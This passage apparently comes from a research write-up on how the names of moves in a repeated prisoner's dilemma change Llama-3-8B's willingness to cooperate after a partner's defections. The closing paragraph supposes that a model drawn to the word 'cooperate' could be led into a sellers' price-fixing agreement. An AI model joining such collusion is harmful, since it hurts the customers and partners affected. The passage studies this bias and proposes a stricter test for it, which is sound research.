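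The same labels can make a model less responsive to its partner. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave Llama-3-8B records of games in which both players had repeatedly defected, then measured how likely it was to cooperate next. The probability was between 36% and 39% with the usual action names and 15% with "Circle" and "Square". These prompts left out the chat format used in the games, so the probabilities may not match the model's behaviour in play. But the difference suggests that the word "Cooperate" makes the model more likely to cooperate even after its partner has defected many times.

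A model's attraction to the word "cooperate" could also cause harm if someone used the word for an agreement between sellers to keep prices high. The renaming experiments don't show how strong this effect would be, because they replaced the usual names with neutral ones. A stricter test would swap the two names, so that "Cooperate" referred to the selfish move. A model that still preferred "Cooperate" would be following the word even though this harmed its partner.
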